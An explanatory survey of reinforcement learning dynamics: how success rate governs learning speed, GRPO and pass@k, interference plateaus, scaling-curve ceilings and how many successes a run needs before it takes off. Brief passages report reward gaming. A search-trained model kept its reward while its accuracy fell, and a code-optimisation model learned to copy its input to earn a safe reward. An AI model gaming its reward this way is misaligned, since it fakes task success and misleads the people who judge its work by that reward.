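# Bootstrapping in reinforcement learning: does earning high reward make a learner better at earning more?

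## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm changes the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers have used it to train programs that play board games and video games or control robot hands, and more recently to train language models to work through mathematics problems.

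Reinforcement learning differs from most machine learning in where the data come from. A program that learns to label photographs trains on a collection that people put together beforehand, while a reinforcement learner trains on the results of its own actions, so its training data change when its behaviour does. Success could therefore lead to further success. Does earning high reward make a learner better at earning more? And can an observer who sees a high reward conclude that more will follow?

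Suppose a language model has to answer the question "What is 17 × 24?" Its policy is the rule it uses to choose what to write, in this case a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. An attempt is one complete answer. A checking program returns a reward of 1 if the final number is 408 and 0 otherwise. Suppose that on a quarter of its attempts the model splits the problem into 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4 and gets it right, while on the rest it writes down a number straight away and gets it wrong. Its success rate, the chance that one attempt by the current policy earns a reward of 1, is 0.25.

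Now the model makes 100 attempts, and about 25 succeed. In an update, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable. Suppose the update raises the success rate to 0.30. The new policy makes the next 100 attempts, and about 30 of them contain the splitting method. Researchers call this on-policy training because the policy trains on attempts it has just made.

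A learner that behaves better collects better data, which in turn improve its behaviour. Silver and Sutton (2025) base a large forecast on this loop in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that human-made data good enough to improve a strong system are running out, and must be replaced by data that get better as the system does. Their example is AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that software can check. It started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million of its own. This shows how much data the loop can supply when checking is automatic, but not how much the later proofs helped the learner compared with the earlier ones.

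The loop also doesn't guarantee that learning accelerates. In the multiplication example, improvement has to stop when the success rate reaches 1, because there are no failures left to correct. The speed of learning depends on the success rate, and falls to zero as that rate approaches either 0 or 1.

### Other meanings of "bootstrapping"

People often call this loop bootstrapping, but reinforcement learning textbooks use the word for something narrower. Many algorithms keep value estimates, which are forecasts of how much reward will follow from a given situation. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, uses "bootstrap" for updating one such estimate partly from another, without waiting for the final outcome. In its example, a commuter expects a 30-minute drive home but, after 25 minutes in a traffic jam, expects to need 25 more. A temporal-difference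 learner immediately moves the original forecast from 30 minutes towards 50, whereas a learner that doesn't bootstrap waits until it gets home. Statisticians use the word for resampling one's own data to judge how uncertain an estimate is. From here on, bootstrapping means the loop between behaviour and data. Bootstrapping in the textbook sense can happen without this loop, since a temporal-difference method can forecast the rewards of a policy that never changes.

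### Three claims inside one question

"Able to earn more" can mean quite different things, and the question splits into three claims:

- The trainability claim: high reward implies that further training will raise the reward further.
- The adaptation claim: high reward implies that the policy can improve during a new task while its weights stay fixed.
- The improver claim: high reward implies that the system is good at improving the procedure that produces its improvements.

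All of these claims are false as strict implications. A network that has merely stored "408" as the response to "17 × 24" earns perfect reward on that problem and has nothing left to gain there. The stored string doesn't help it solve 18 × 24, let alone design a better learner. The open questions are under which conditions the claims hold, and how strong the tendency is when they do.

Trainability is how much a learner's reward rises under a stated amount of further training. The amount needs stating because two learners could easily rank differently after thirty updates than after three thousand. To test the claim, an experimenter would give policies with different starting rewards the same further training on the same problems and compare their gains. The claim gains support if policies that start higher gain more, and loses support if they gain less. A positive result would still leave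 some doubt about the cause, since a larger network might both start higher and gain more without the reward having any influence. Comparing saved copies of one network from different points in its training rules out differences in network size. However, the later copies have also been through more updates, and long training may change a network's plasticity, its capacity to change usefully when it trains on new data.

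The adaptation claim needs a different experiment. Some policies take in a record of what has happened so far along with the current situation, and they get better during a task with no change to their weights. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the sign of this in-context improvement, meaning that performance rises as information about the task accumulates in the policy's input. To test for it, the experimenter freezes the weights, sets an unfamiliar task, and plots reward against the number of attempts. A rising curve confirms in-context adaptation, while a flat one counts against it, even at high reward, because the policy was already that good on its first attempt. The task must also be unlike those used in training. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains over many tasks to produce a policy that can adapt within each one, and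 early systems of this kind did well only on tasks close to their training tasks. One hypothesis reported in the survey is that those networks identified the most similar training task and behaved as if they were in it.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives the most ambitious argument for linking reward to adaptation. A rich environment can present more situations than an agent with limited capacity can store responses for. An early human, for example, might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, face polar bears or lions, and build with ice or mud. An agent that earns high reward in whichever situations it faces can't have known all the right responses in advance, so it must have learned some of them along the way.

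The inference looks sound where its premise holds, so the main question is how often it holds. Silver and colleagues themselves describe situations that require innate knowledge, such as a newborn gazelle having to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn. The premise also fails for the multiplication problem and any other task narrow enough for a network to store. They don't guarantee how quickly a learning agent will learn, and they accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. Their "learning" includes both weight changes and other kinds of adaptation, and Silver and Sutton likewise count both weight updates and in-context adaptation as reinforcement learning. Showing that an agent must have adapted therefore doesn't show which kind of adaptation occurred.

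The improver claim is that systems that earn more reward on ordinary tasks also build better successors. It concerns the improver, the part of a system that proposes changes to the system. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as an advanced learning system but not a fully self-improving one, because it used feedback on its performance to play better while its learning algorithm stayed the same. Improver ability is the quality of the successors a system produces from a given starting system and computing budget. A fair test gives several improvers the same starting system and computing time, then checks whether their reward on ordinary tasks predicts the quality of the successors they produce.

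*Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* (2021), a reply to *Reward is enough*, says that the original paper left out an aspect of intelligence, the ability to design reinforcement learners, and asks whether any environment gives agents an incentive to do this. If training never rewards that work, a high reward is at best indirect evidence of skill at it.

### Level, rate and ability

Two learners can both be described as "doing well" on the same set of problems, one because its success rate is high and the other because its success rate is rising quickly. For example, the first might have a success rate of 0.90 after gaining 0.01 over its last hundred updates, and the second a rate of 0.30 after gaining 0.20. Neither the success rate nor the past gain is trainability, which concerns the next hundred updates. The first learner can also gain at most 0.10 on these problems, whatever its capacities,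 so a small gain may only reflect that limit.

Small gains are also hard to detect when a model already scores near the maximum. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a record of training runs on a small budget, reports a model that started at 89.5% on a mathematics task and reached 90.5%. Each score comes from 200 problems, so the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, and the 1-point gain is indistinguishable from zero.

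Reward and ability also don't always rise together. One of Verma's models learned to answer questions using a search engine, and its training reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, since answers could earn reward without being right. In the same set of runs, reward lagged behind the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 updates, so a short plateau in reward was weak evidence that learning had stopped. Verma warns that this lag was measured in particular runs and is not a universal constant. The more general concern is that accuracy can fall while reward holds steady, so testing any of the three claims requires a measure of ability separate from the training reward.

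### How developers train language models

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, which are trained in several stages. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Verma gives the example of a model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions about capitals. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *WildTrace* (2026) lists two further methods as typical of current practice: direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers where one is marked as better, and reinforcement learning.

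The dominant form for reasoning problems, according to *PaperGym* (2026), is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program or answer key checks each attempt. The multiplication example is a simple case of RLVR. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a short but real run, which started from a model that could already follow instructions. Each batch contained 128 problems with five sampled attempts at each, or 640 attempts in total. A program extracted the final answer from each attempt and scored it 1 or 0. Training lasted 30 updates. In this report, "base model" means the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion, even if, as here, it has already had some fine-tuning.

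In such a run, the attempts improve along with the policy, but the problems usually come from a fixed set. *Frontier Learning* (2026) describes how these problems stop being useful for training once the policy passes a certain level of capability.

The run above used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm. Any such algorithm needs a standard for what counts as a good score, since a success means more on a hard problem than on an easy one. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. GRPO instead samples a group of attempts at the same problem and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In Verma's worked example, four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the tokens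 of the two successes more probable and those of the two failures less probable, with a cap on the size of any one update.

With scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the one success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often. In one of Verma's mathematics runs, with a 32-billion-parameter model, the loss (the quantity the update tries to reduce) was zero on 70% of the updates.

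Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. For a single problem with success rate p and independent attempts, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. The model that gets 17 × 24 right a quarter of the time has a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@4 of 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 0.68. Experimenters don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a batch of attempts. With the earlier scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1, five of the six possible pairs contain a success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 5/6. At large k, pass@k averaged over a set of problems gives coverage, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in many attempts.

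Coverage and pass@1 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves problem A half the time and problem B a tenth of the time. Its average pass@1 is 0.30, and with 64 attempts it almost certainly solves both. If training then raises its success rate on A to 0.90 and lowers its rate on B to zero, average pass@1 rises to 0.45, but average pass@64 falls from nearly 1 to 0.50. Verma measured a much milder version of this pattern, with pass@1 up by about two points and pass@64 down by about three, and interpreted it as sharpening, meaning that training had raised the probability of answers the model could already produce without adding new ones. Differences of two or three points from small-budget runs are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show why we can't tell from a rise in pass@1 (the success rate) alone whether a model has gained any new ability.

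## Why does earning reward make more reward easier to learn, and why does this stop?

Learning can speed up and then slow down even when the learner has only one choice to make. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, the right one, which earns a reward of 1, and the wrong one, which earns 0. Its success rate is J = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u is a single adjustable number called a logit. The policy is right about 1% of the time when u is −4.6, half the time when u is 0, and about 99% of the time when u is 4.6.

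### How fast one skill improves

Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO change u in proportion to the slope of the average reward with respect to u. The average reward is J, and its slope is J(1 − J), so u rises at speed J(1 − J). The factor J appears because only successful attempts earn reward, and they make up a share J of all attempts. The factor 1 − J is how much each success raises u, and it shrinks as success becomes more likely.

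A small change in u changes J by J(1 − J) times as much, so the same expression comes in a second time:

Speed of J under reinforcement learning = [J(1 − J)]²

A supervised learner sees the right action every time and doesn't have to stumble on it. Standard supervised training raises the logarithm of J, which pushes u up at speed 1 − J. This gives:

Speed of J under supervised learning = J(1 − J)²

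The two speeds differ by a factor of J. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) traces this factor to the link between a reinforcement learner's performance and its data. A learner that rarely succeeds produces little data worth learning from.

| Success rate J | Speed under reinforcement learning | Speed under supervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.000098 | 0.0098 |
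| 0.1 | 0.0081 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.0081 | 0.0090 |
| 0.99 | 0.000098 | 0.000099 |

The reinforcement learner improves faster as its success rate J rises to 0.5, then more slowly as J rises further. At J = 0.01 it improves about 640 times more slowly than at J = 0.5, and about 100 times more slowly than a supervised learner with the same success rate.

With time measured in units that make the learning rate 1, the reinforcement learner takes 108 units to go from a 1% success rate to 50%, including 95 to reach 10%. The supervised learner goes from 1% to 50% in 5.6 units. If both start from 0.1%, the reinforcement learner needs about 1,013 units and the supervised learner 7.9. While the reinforcement learner's success rate J is small, it grows at a rate close to J², so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before (51 units from 1% to 2%, then 26 from 2% to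 4%).

The loop is strongest here, but better data explains only part of the acceleration. The supervised learner also speeds up until J reaches one third, because the same change in u shifts a moderate probability more than one near 0 or 1. The loop explains even less of the slow finish. Both learners slow down because they have fewer mistakes left to correct, and getting from 50% to 99% takes the reinforcement learner 108 units and the supervised learner 103.

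The slow start also depends on what the algorithm maximises. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes MaxRL, which maximises the logarithm of the success rate, J. This divides the gradient by J and, in the two-action problem, gives the reinforcement learner exactly the supervised learner's speed. But the algorithm has to estimate the gradient from a limited number of attempts. With N attempts per problem, the gradient grows by a factor of (1 − (1 − J)^N)/J, which can't exceed N. At J = 0.01 and N = 8, the factor is 7.7, whereas dividing by J would give a factor of 100.

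### When a group of attempts teaches nothing

The same limit on attempts affects GRPO more severely, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. In a group of eight independent attempts with success rate J, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 1 − J⁸ − (1 − J)⁸. That is about 0.8% when J is 0.001, 7.7% at 0.01, 99% at 0.5 and 7.7% at 0.99. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts therefore produces a useful group only about once in 125 groups.

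When outcomes within a group differ, GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the update from a rare success. Without this division, learning is about 640 times slower at J = 0.01 than at J = 0.5. The division would reduce that to about 127 times with very large groups, but it reduces it only to about 450 times with groups of eight, because it has no effect on a group with no successes.

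Larger groups help most when J is close to 0 or 1. At J = 0.5, a group of 4 has mixed outcomes 88% of the time, and a group of 16 almost always does. At J = 0.01, the figures are 4% and 15%. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics and found that groups of 4 and 16 produced nearly the same average reward curve, with more scatter for the smaller groups. This suggests that small groups are adequate for problems of middling difficulty, but the result may not hold for problems that a model almost never solves.

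Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested ways to handle uninformative groups, using an 8-billion-parameter model and 16 attempts per mathematics problem. Leaving these groups out of the batch raised the level at which the reward eventually flattened, and so did permanently retiring any problem once the model's success rate on it reached 0.9. At that success rate, a group of 16 still has mixed outcomes 81% of the time, so the rule retires some problems while the model could still learn from them. Khatri and colleagues justify the rule by observing that a problem that has become easy usually stays easy.

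### Several skills in one network

So far the learner has had one skill to learn. A real network learns many at once and stores them in shared weights, so progress on one skill can undo progress on another. Schaul and colleagues built about the smallest problem in which this happens. In situation A or B, the policy picks action 1 or 2. Action 1 is right in A, and action 2 is right in B. Each situation has its own weight, and a third, shared weight favours action 1 in both, so raising it improves the policy in A but makes it worse in B.

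Call the two success rates J_A and J_B. Across the three weights, the gradient of J_A is J_A(1 − J_A) times (1, 0, 1), and the gradient of J_B is J_B(1 − J_B) times (0, 1, −1). The cosine of the angle between two gradients measures whether they pull the same way: it is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. Here it is −1/2 throughout training. When the learner follows the sum of the two gradients, J_A changes at this speed:

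2[J_A(1 − J_A)]² − J_A(1 − J_A) × J_B(1 − J_B)

The first term is the progress from practising A, and the second is the damage from practising B. The learner practises both situations equally often. If it starts with J_A = 0.05 and J_B = 0.20, J_B rises at a rate of 0.044 while J_A falls at a rate of 0.003, so the learner gets worse at the situation where it was already weaker.

Schaul and colleagues call the set of starting points where this happens a winner-take-all region. When both success rates are close to zero, the learner is in such a region whenever one rate is more than twice the other. If starting points near zero are spread evenly over all directions, about 59% of them are in such a region.

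By the time the learner has mastered B, its success rate in A has fallen below where it started, so it now improves at A at the very slow speeds in the first rows of the table. Total reward stays almost flat for a long time and then rises again. In simulations where the two success rates initially added up to 0.2, half of the runs hit a plateau flat enough to make learning about ten times slower than in a balanced run.

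These plateaus arise when situations compete for a shared weight and current success affects future data. Schaul and colleagues removed these causes one at a time, and removing either eliminated the plateaus. They ended the competition by giving each situation its own network or table entries. They broke the link between success and data by choosing actions uniformly at random during training, or by training on the right answers directly. With both causes present, a fifth of the runs passed through an even slower plateau, with a learning speed of 0.00001 or less. Partly breaking the link also helps in principle, because mixing in 10% random actions guarantees some successes to learn from at J = 0. Schaul and colleagues write that this advantage of off-policy data, which is usually known for causing trouble, surprised some of them.

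Schaul and colleagues then ran the same kind of problem with eight situations and eight actions. Most runs learned roughly three of the eight skills before reaching a first plateau. After that they learned one skill at a time, with exponentially longer plateaus in between. Schaul and colleagues suggest two reasons why the plateaus lengthen. Performance on the last skill has been declining for the longest time while the others were learned, so it starts improving from the lowest level. Learning it also requires changes to the weights that leave the seven finished skills intact, and there are fewer such changes than there were at the start.

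In this setting, a higher total reward goes with slower learning of the remaining skills. It is much less clear how often this happens in practice. The setting is designed so that all eight skills compete, and Schaul and colleagues point out that many large reinforcement learning systems show no visible plateaus, possibly because their skills help each other more than they conflict.

Language models do show interference. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained small models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and checked how each update changed the probability of known correct solutions to other problems. As training went on, the updates increasingly lowered these probabilities, even while average accuracy rose. Nguyen and colleagues call this a winner-take-all effect, in which problems the base model already often solves supply most of the successes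 and so dominate the updates. The known solutions came from the base model, so their probabilities could also fall because a trained model switched to other correct solutions. But such a switch wouldn't lower pass@128 (the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts), and saved copies of the models with stronger interference also had larger losses in pass@128.

*ReSI-Math* (2026) trains a model on one problem at a time and counts successes directly. Retraining on one target problem raised success on it from 11 of 16 attempts to all 16, but success on a family of problems that the model had previously mastered fell from 64 of 64 attempts to 23 of 64. Accuracy on a broader set fell from 78.1% to 75.0%. Training on a single problem probably exaggerates these losses, since an ordinary batch would have included other problems and corrected some of the damage.

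### What long training runs show

A training run on thousands of problems adds up thousands of these curves, and the total can be surprisingly regular. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) looking for a formula that predicts reward from computing effort. They settled on this one:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the average success rate on 1,000 held-out problems after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is its starting value. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

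The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. Fitting the formula to the first half gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the second half followed the predicted curve closely. The fitted values, about 10,900 GPU-hours for C_mid and 1.70 for B, imply that the model had made 21% of its eventual gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, 93% after 50,000 and 98% after 100,000, so the second half of the run added only about 5% of the total gain.

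The evidence that the success rate flattens is strong. Fits to different stretches of the run all put its ceiling between 0.645 and 0.655, whereas a power law fitted to the first half predicted that the success rate would eventually reach 1.0.

The evidence for a slow start is much weaker, even though the fitted curve is S-shaped. Khatri and colleagues usually excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours from their fits, and in that period reward rose quickly and almost in a straight line. This needn't contradict the two-action model, because their language model had already had supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning and so may have started with many problems in the range where learning is fast.

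Ghosh and colleagues also saw a slow start, followed by a rapid phase and a plateau, but they attribute this pattern to momentum and the use of slightly outdated attempts. With momentum, the optimiser carries over part of each previous update, so it takes time to build up speed. Their curve fits the training reward well, with an R² of at least 0.91. However, the time scale was chosen to fit the data, so the good fit doesn't show whether the slow start came from momentum or from a low initial success rate.

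#### What sets the ceiling

In the two-action model the ceiling is always 1, and the learner reaches it with enough training. In the large runs the ceiling is lower and depends partly on the training setup. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 just by doing the arithmetic in the model's final layer more precisely. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 raised it from 0.610 to 0.645, though the halfway point then came more than four times later. A larger model reached 0.710. Repeated runs varied by about 0.02, so these differences are unlikely to be noise. Many other choices, such as how to normalise advantages, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

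A flat reward curve is therefore poor evidence that a model has nothing left to learn, because the model may just have learned all it can from one training procedure.

#### Can anyone see the ceiling coming?

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it is often impossible to predict early in a run where reward will level off. Shen and colleagues trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Most of their runs ended before reward levelled off, and those runs fitted a simpler rule, in which each tenfold increase in computation added the same amount to the success rate. The amount was larger for models that had seen more games in pre-training. This rule has no ceiling, and they conclude that only runs long enough to reach the plateau can locate it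 reliably.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two rules, the S-curve and the straight line. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics plus some programming. Over the first 200 updates, both rules fitted almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable. The researchers then continued training to 350 updates, nearly doubling the computation. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run bent towards a plateau. Although the two runs used mostly the same problems, the early curves weren't enough to tell which would slow down.

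Khatri and colleagues also extrapolated their fit to only between two and three times the effort it covered. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that such formulas are valuable mainly for prediction, and sets the harder test of checking fitted laws against runs with ten or a hundred times more computation.

The straight line is compatible with the two-action model, because a mixture of two-action problems can produce it. Suppose a benchmark contains equal numbers of unrelated problems with starting success rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. They reach 50% after about 13, 108 and 1,013 units of training. Each tenfold increase in training brings roughly one more group of problems past 50%, so the average success rate rises by similar amounts and levels off when no groups remain. Cheng and colleagues derive both rules from a different model, in which training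 shifts probability between problem-solving strategies, and they prove only that each rule is a good approximation over a limited range. Because quite different mechanisms can produce the same curves, a good fit is only weak evidence for any one of them.

### Where the two-action model stops applying

The two-action model's most serious omission is that skills can help each other. Suppose a problem takes L steps and a learner gets each step right with probability q, so its success rate is q^L. At q = 0.8, it solves 64% of two-step problems but only 1.2% of 20-step problems. If practice on two-step problems raises q to 0.95, success on 20-step problems rises to 36%, even if the learner has never learned from a 20-step success. The two-action model would have predicted a very long wait for that improvement.

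Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, prove a version of this for a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the networks in language models. The network already performs each operation perfectly but has to learn which one to apply next, and it is rewarded only for the final answer. If it trains only on long chains of operations, the initial gradient is exponentially small, while supervised training still works because it gives feedback at every step. When training mixes chains of different lengths, the short ones make the longer ones learnable.

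Progress is steady when each problem length is a modest multiple of the one before. When the gaps are large, reward stalls for long periods and then jumps, because even at q = 0.95 the success rate on 100-step problems is only 0.6%. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on multiplication problems with different mixtures of digit lengths. A plateau can therefore come from competing skills or from a lack of problems of intermediate difficulty, and the reward curve alone isn't enough to tell which.

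The exact speeds don't carry over to large models either. The figure of 640 depends on each step being proportional to the gradient. Khatri and colleagues, like most developers of language models, use a form of Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. When gradients shrink, Adam partly restores the step size, so a gradient 100 times smaller doesn't necessarily make learning 100 times slower. The general pattern should still hold, with little to learn from when reward is very low or close to its maximum.

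The equations also describe averages over unlimited attempts, where even a success rate of one in a million produces a tiny, steady improvement. A real learner makes a limited number of attempts and may never succeed, in which case the loop doesn't start.

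## How much success does a learner need before the loop starts?

One lucky success is rarely enough. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a puzzle game and found that a run needed about 35 groups of attempts, each containing at least one success, to have an even chance of learning a new action. They could calculate the expected number before training because they had built both the game and the models. The figure of 35 is specific to that game, and at least one other task needs far more. A learner can start with no success on a task if the reward scores its better failures above its worse ones, or if easier problems teach it part of the skill.

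### A game in which the better action is rare

In the game, an obstacle such as a locked chest blocks the exit from a room, and two tools, such as a key and a hammer, lie beside it. The player earns a reward of 1 for leaving within a limited number of moves. Normally the key works on 80% of tries and the hammer does nothing. In 5% of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. A failed try looks the same in both cases, so the player has to judge from repeated failures whether the lock has changed.

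After k failures, the probability that it has changed is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k), which is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the player has one try left after one failure, they win 63% of the time with the key and 21% with the hammer. If they have one try left after two failures, they win 35% of the time with the key and 57% with the hammer. The best policy is therefore to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

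Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained language models of about 10 million parameters from scratch on 9 million of these games, played by a scripted Bayesian player that switched tools with a probability equal to its current belief that the lock had changed. They measured what a model had learned by its switch probability, which is the probability it gave the hammer divided by the total it gave the two tools. After two failures, the switch probability was 56%, close to the scripted player's 57%.

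GRPO training then improved both decisions. The models' probability of switching tools after two failures rose from 56% to 77%, and after one failure, when switching is a mistake, it fell from 22% to 10%. These models already tried both tools often before this training.

To make the right switch rare, the researchers replaced most of the example games with games by a player that switched only after four failures. After two failures, the hammer then appeared in between 1 in 23 and 1 in 23,000 decisions. They did 210 training runs across seven levels of rarity, testing each on nine rules (a rule pairs an obstacle with its usual tool). The model learned to switch on none of the rules in 138 runs, on all nine in 53, and on some of them in only 19.

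The switch probabilities for different rules rise together because the model learns a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failures. In one run, the model never tried the other tool on one rule during reinforcement learning, yet its switch probability on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues say a run takes off when it learns more than half of the rules. At the level where the hammer was most common, 21 of 30 runs took off. None of the 90 runs took off at levels where the hammer appeared in 1 in 232 decisions or fewer.

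### Counting successful groups

Between those levels, runs with the same settings could end either way. The researchers found that they could predict the odds by counting successful groups, meaning groups in which at least one attempt switches after two or three failures and wins. Let qᵢ be the base model's chance of doing this in one attempt at problem i. If each group has N attempts and each problem comes up r times, the expected number of successful groups is:

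D = Σ r[1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N]

They fitted a curve to 400 runs:

Chance of take-off = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ D))

This gives a chance of about 10% when D is 10, 50% when D is 35 and 90% when D is 80.

The count explains why larger groups did worse on the same budget of 102,400 attempts. With the most common switch, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. With groups of 256, the budget covers only 400 problems. The lock has changed in about 20 of these, and the move limit allows a win by late switching in only half of those, so at most about 10 groups can succeed, however often the model uses the hammer.

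Groups of 4 cover 25,600 problems, including about 640 that a learner can win by switching late. If 3% of attempts at those problems succeed, about 73 groups contain a success. A large group is more likely to contain a rare success, but a fixed budget allows fewer large groups, and a second success in the same group adds little.

Repeating problems creates more groups. When the researchers showed the model the same 400 problems eight times each, with eight times as many attempts in total, all 10 runs took off. Repetition also helped when the number of groups was held fixed. With groups of 4, the number of runs that took off rose from 6 of 10 when the model saw each problem once to 10 of 10 when it saw each one 32 times. The formula doesn't account for this benefit because it uses the base model's success rate throughout, whereas practice raises the success rate on repeated problems.

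The failures at 1 in 232 came from too small a budget of attempts. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs took off, close to the 15.1 the curve had predicted. For a switch ten times rarer, the curve predicts a 50% chance of take-off at about 40 times the original budget. Restarting wastes some of that budget. When the researchers divided one long run into two, four or eight restarts from the base model, the number of random seeds with any take-off fell from 9 of 10 to 7, 5 and 3, respectively.

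This is good evidence that the number of successful groups matters more than the number of attempts or distinct problems. This pattern held under twelve changes to the training method and for models from 1.3 to 85 million parameters. The number of successful groups a run needed was much less stable. Lower learning rates or a simpler optimiser doubled or tripled it, and dividing advantages by the group's spread, as standard GRPO does, raised it by about half. All the runs tested only one kind of decision in one artificial game.

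### How a high reward can make a better action rarer

In the runs where the switch was too rare at the start to become common, training lowered the hammer's probability, already small in the base model, by between a quarter and a half. These models were already doing well, since a player that never gives up on the key wins about nine games in ten.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues attribute the decline to training that kept rewarding the key, which usually works, and couldn't reward a tool the model didn't use. Another possible cause is that training discourages switching after one failure, when the odds in the game still favor the key. The network uses the same weights to decide after two failures, so some of that discouragement probably carries over unless enough winning switches counteract it.

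A safe alternative can also keep the loop from starting. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a maze in which a policy can head for a goal or for a safe square that gives a fixed reward. At the start, the policy reached the goal on roughly 20% of its attempts, so trying for it was worth about 0.2. The policy stopped using the safe square when its reward was 0.1, but quickly stopped trying for the goal when the safe reward was 0.3 or more. Practice might have made the goal worth more than 0.3, but the policy stopped trying for it before it could improve.

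Ramasubramanian and colleagues found this in a more realistic task, in which a 1.7-billion-parameter language model rewrote slow C++ programs to run faster. A wrong program earned 0, and a correct one earned its speed-up, so copying the input earned 1. At the start, 74.4% of attempts were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. They trained the model with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. With both algorithms, the model learned to copy the input, which left more than 98% of its programs correct and its average reward just under 1. But even the best of 1,024 attempts at a problem was typically no faster than the original.

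In this case, reward rose while the chance of finding anything better almost disappeared. Ramasubramanian and colleagues' own method, TailRL, avoided this by giving more weight to rare high rewards. MaxRL, described in the previous section, maximises the logarithm of the success rate, and TailRL extends it to rewards that can take many values. For each level of reward, TailRL divides the credit among the attempts in the group that exceeded that level.

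Suppose one attempt in a group of 16 scores 1 and the rest score 0.5, while in a second group of 16, eight score 0.5 and eight score 0. Subtracting each group's average gives the perfect attempt an advantage of 0.47 and each better attempt in the second group an advantage of 0.25. TailRL keeps the 0.47 but cuts the 0.25 to 0.03, so common improvements no longer outweigh the rare success. In the programming task, TailRL reached an average reward of 2.92, and the best of 1,024 attempts averaged a 7.7-fold speed-up, but the model made more mistakes on single attempts.

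#### A case where thousands of successes weren't enough

Ramasubramanian and colleagues also varied the starting success rate directly, by saving copies of a small maze-solving model at seven points in its supervised training. The copies found a shortest path on 0.012% to 0.83% of attempts. Only a shortest path earned the full reward of 1, but attempts that ended nearer the goal earned partial credit.

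Each reinforcement learning run then made about 20 million attempts, in groups of 16. Even at the lowest starting rate, about 2,500 groups would have contained a shortest path if that rate had stayed constant. That is about 70 times the 35 groups that gave even odds in the puzzle game. Yet GRPO and RLOO didn't reliably improve from the lowest starting points, while TailRL did.

This is probably because the rate didn't stay constant. Under GRPO and RLOO, the model's choices lost most of their variety in the first few hundred updates. At the original rate, 300 updates would have included only about 150 shortest paths, along with more than a million attempts that earned partial credit or nothing. The number of successes therefore isn't enough to predict take-off, which also depends on how strongly other rewards pull the policy away from shortest paths.

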